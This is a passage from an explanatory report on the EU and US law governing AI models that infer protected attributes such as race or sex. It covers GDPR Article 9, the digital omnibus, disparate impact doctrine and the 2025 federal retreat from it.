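The main dispute was over how strict the first condition should be. The European Commission had proposed that processing need only be "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the Council and Parliament restored strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

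These conditions make some of the audits in earlier sections difficult. A company might not be allowed to share its ethnicity data with an outside research team, although a contractor working under the company's control might not count as another party. The deletion rule suits a single test better than the continuing checks that Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend for medical models. Because the permission is for bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, a company could more easily justify comparing error rates between groups than training a probe, which shows only whether the model encodes the attribute. But the company might justify a probe as a step towards correcting a gap in error rates it had already found, since methods such as LEACE also need labels.

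Article 4a states that companies may test systems outside the high-risk class for bias but don't have to. The AI Act does require bias checks for high-risk systems, but the regulation that added Article 4a postponed that duty until 2 December 2027 for hiring, education and similar systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Which omnibus changes are in force

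The Commission proposed two sets of changes in November 2025, both known as the "digital omnibus". The set on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It created Article 4a and banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but it did not change the ban on biometric categorisation.

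The other set would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. An early draft would have largely settled the dispute in favour of the narrow reading by limiting most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a special category. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* describes this limit as a step back from *Lindenapotheke*. But the Commission dropped the change from its final proposal, as Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

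The Commission proposed an exception for special-category data that remain in an AI model or its training data despite efforts to keep them out. A developer who found such data would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing them. This comes close to allowing models to encode sensitive data while restricting the use and extraction of those data. It is unclear, though, whether an attribute that a model can infer would count as data "in" the model.

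The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks with the European Parliament come next, so Article 9 and the court's interpretation of it still apply for now.

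### Outcomes and reliance in US law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9. A company that trains a model that encodes people's race but never acts on that information will usually not break federal discrimination law, which applies to decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like. Plaintiffs can challenge such a decision in two main ways.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The plaintiff has to prove intent. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company had not shown that they were related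 to the work. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that does less harm.

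EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, in addition to the GDPR's rules. The table shows how the American rules and Article 9 of the GDPR apply to a hiring model that has learned to recognise race although it was not built to predict it.

| What the model does | Article 9 of the GDPR, broad reading | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
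| Encodes race, does not use it, selects groups equally | Applies | No claim | No claim |
| Uses race, but overall selection rates are equal | Applies | Possible, if the plaintiff can prove intent | Usually no claim |
| Does not use race, but selects one group much less often | Applies if the data can reveal race | No claim | Possible, unless the employer justifies the practice |

Intent is difficult to prove when nobody told the model to consider race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer discriminates because of sex if changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice. Karvonen and Marks ran almost exactly this test on models, changing only names and pronouns, and found that decisions flipped. A plaintiff could argue that an employer who adopts such decisions is responsible for the model's reliance on sex. The employer could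 answer that it didn't know about that reliance, and that a model has no intentions for a court to attribute to the employer.

The case against Workday suggests how hard it is for plaintiffs to show intentional discrimination. In 2024 the judge dismissed that claim but let the disparate impact claims continue. A court might rule differently if an employer had seen an audit like Karvonen and Marks's and kept using the model, though knowing about a disparity is not by itself the same as intending it.

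If a plaintiff can prove that a decision was based on sex, statistical accuracy is generally no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay about 15% more into a pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average. Similarly, if a model correctly learned a difference between groups, its accuracy would not be a defence to disparate treatment.

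Disparate impact is judged by outcomes, so it can be assessed without establishing what the model inferred. Under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In Karvonen and Marks's selective test, GPT-4o accepted White applicants at half the rate of Black applicants, a gap of 6.3 percentage points and well below that threshold. The same gap between rates of 80% and 73.7% would give a ratio of 0.92 and pass. An employer can calculate the ratio without examining the model's internals, as long as it knows each applicant's group.

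American lenders often don't know applicants' race because federal credit rules generally forbid them to ask, with exceptions that include mortgages and certain self-tests. The testing dilemma therefore exists in the United States too. Using data on race to correct a model is also legally risky. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Court held that fear of a disparate impact lawsuit did not justify discarding the results without strong evidence that the city would have lost.

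Rules that cover only a model's inputs can miss attributes the model infers. A 2024 federal health regulation required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use input variables measuring race, sex or age. A network whose only input is a chest X-ray has no such variable, even if it can infer those attributes from the image.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

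In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told staff to close by 30 September any pending charges based only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began the process of removing disparate impact from its credit rules. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

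Supporters of the order argue that disparate impact liability pushes employers to balance outcomes by race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself unequal treatment. Opponents reply that intent is often impossible to prove, so unjustified barriers would remain without it. Inferred attributes strengthen the opponents' argument, because a model can reproduce old discrimination without anyone intending it.

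An executive order can't repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains in Title VII. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that plaintiffs can also use it under the Fair Housing Act. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The age claim against Workday, which rests on disparate impact, was still before the court in November 2026. But enforcement now falls to private plaintiffs and states instead of federal agencies. A federal agency can demand records from an employer before anyone sues, while rejected applicants usually have to get a lawsuit past its first stages before they can see any data on how the software treated other people.
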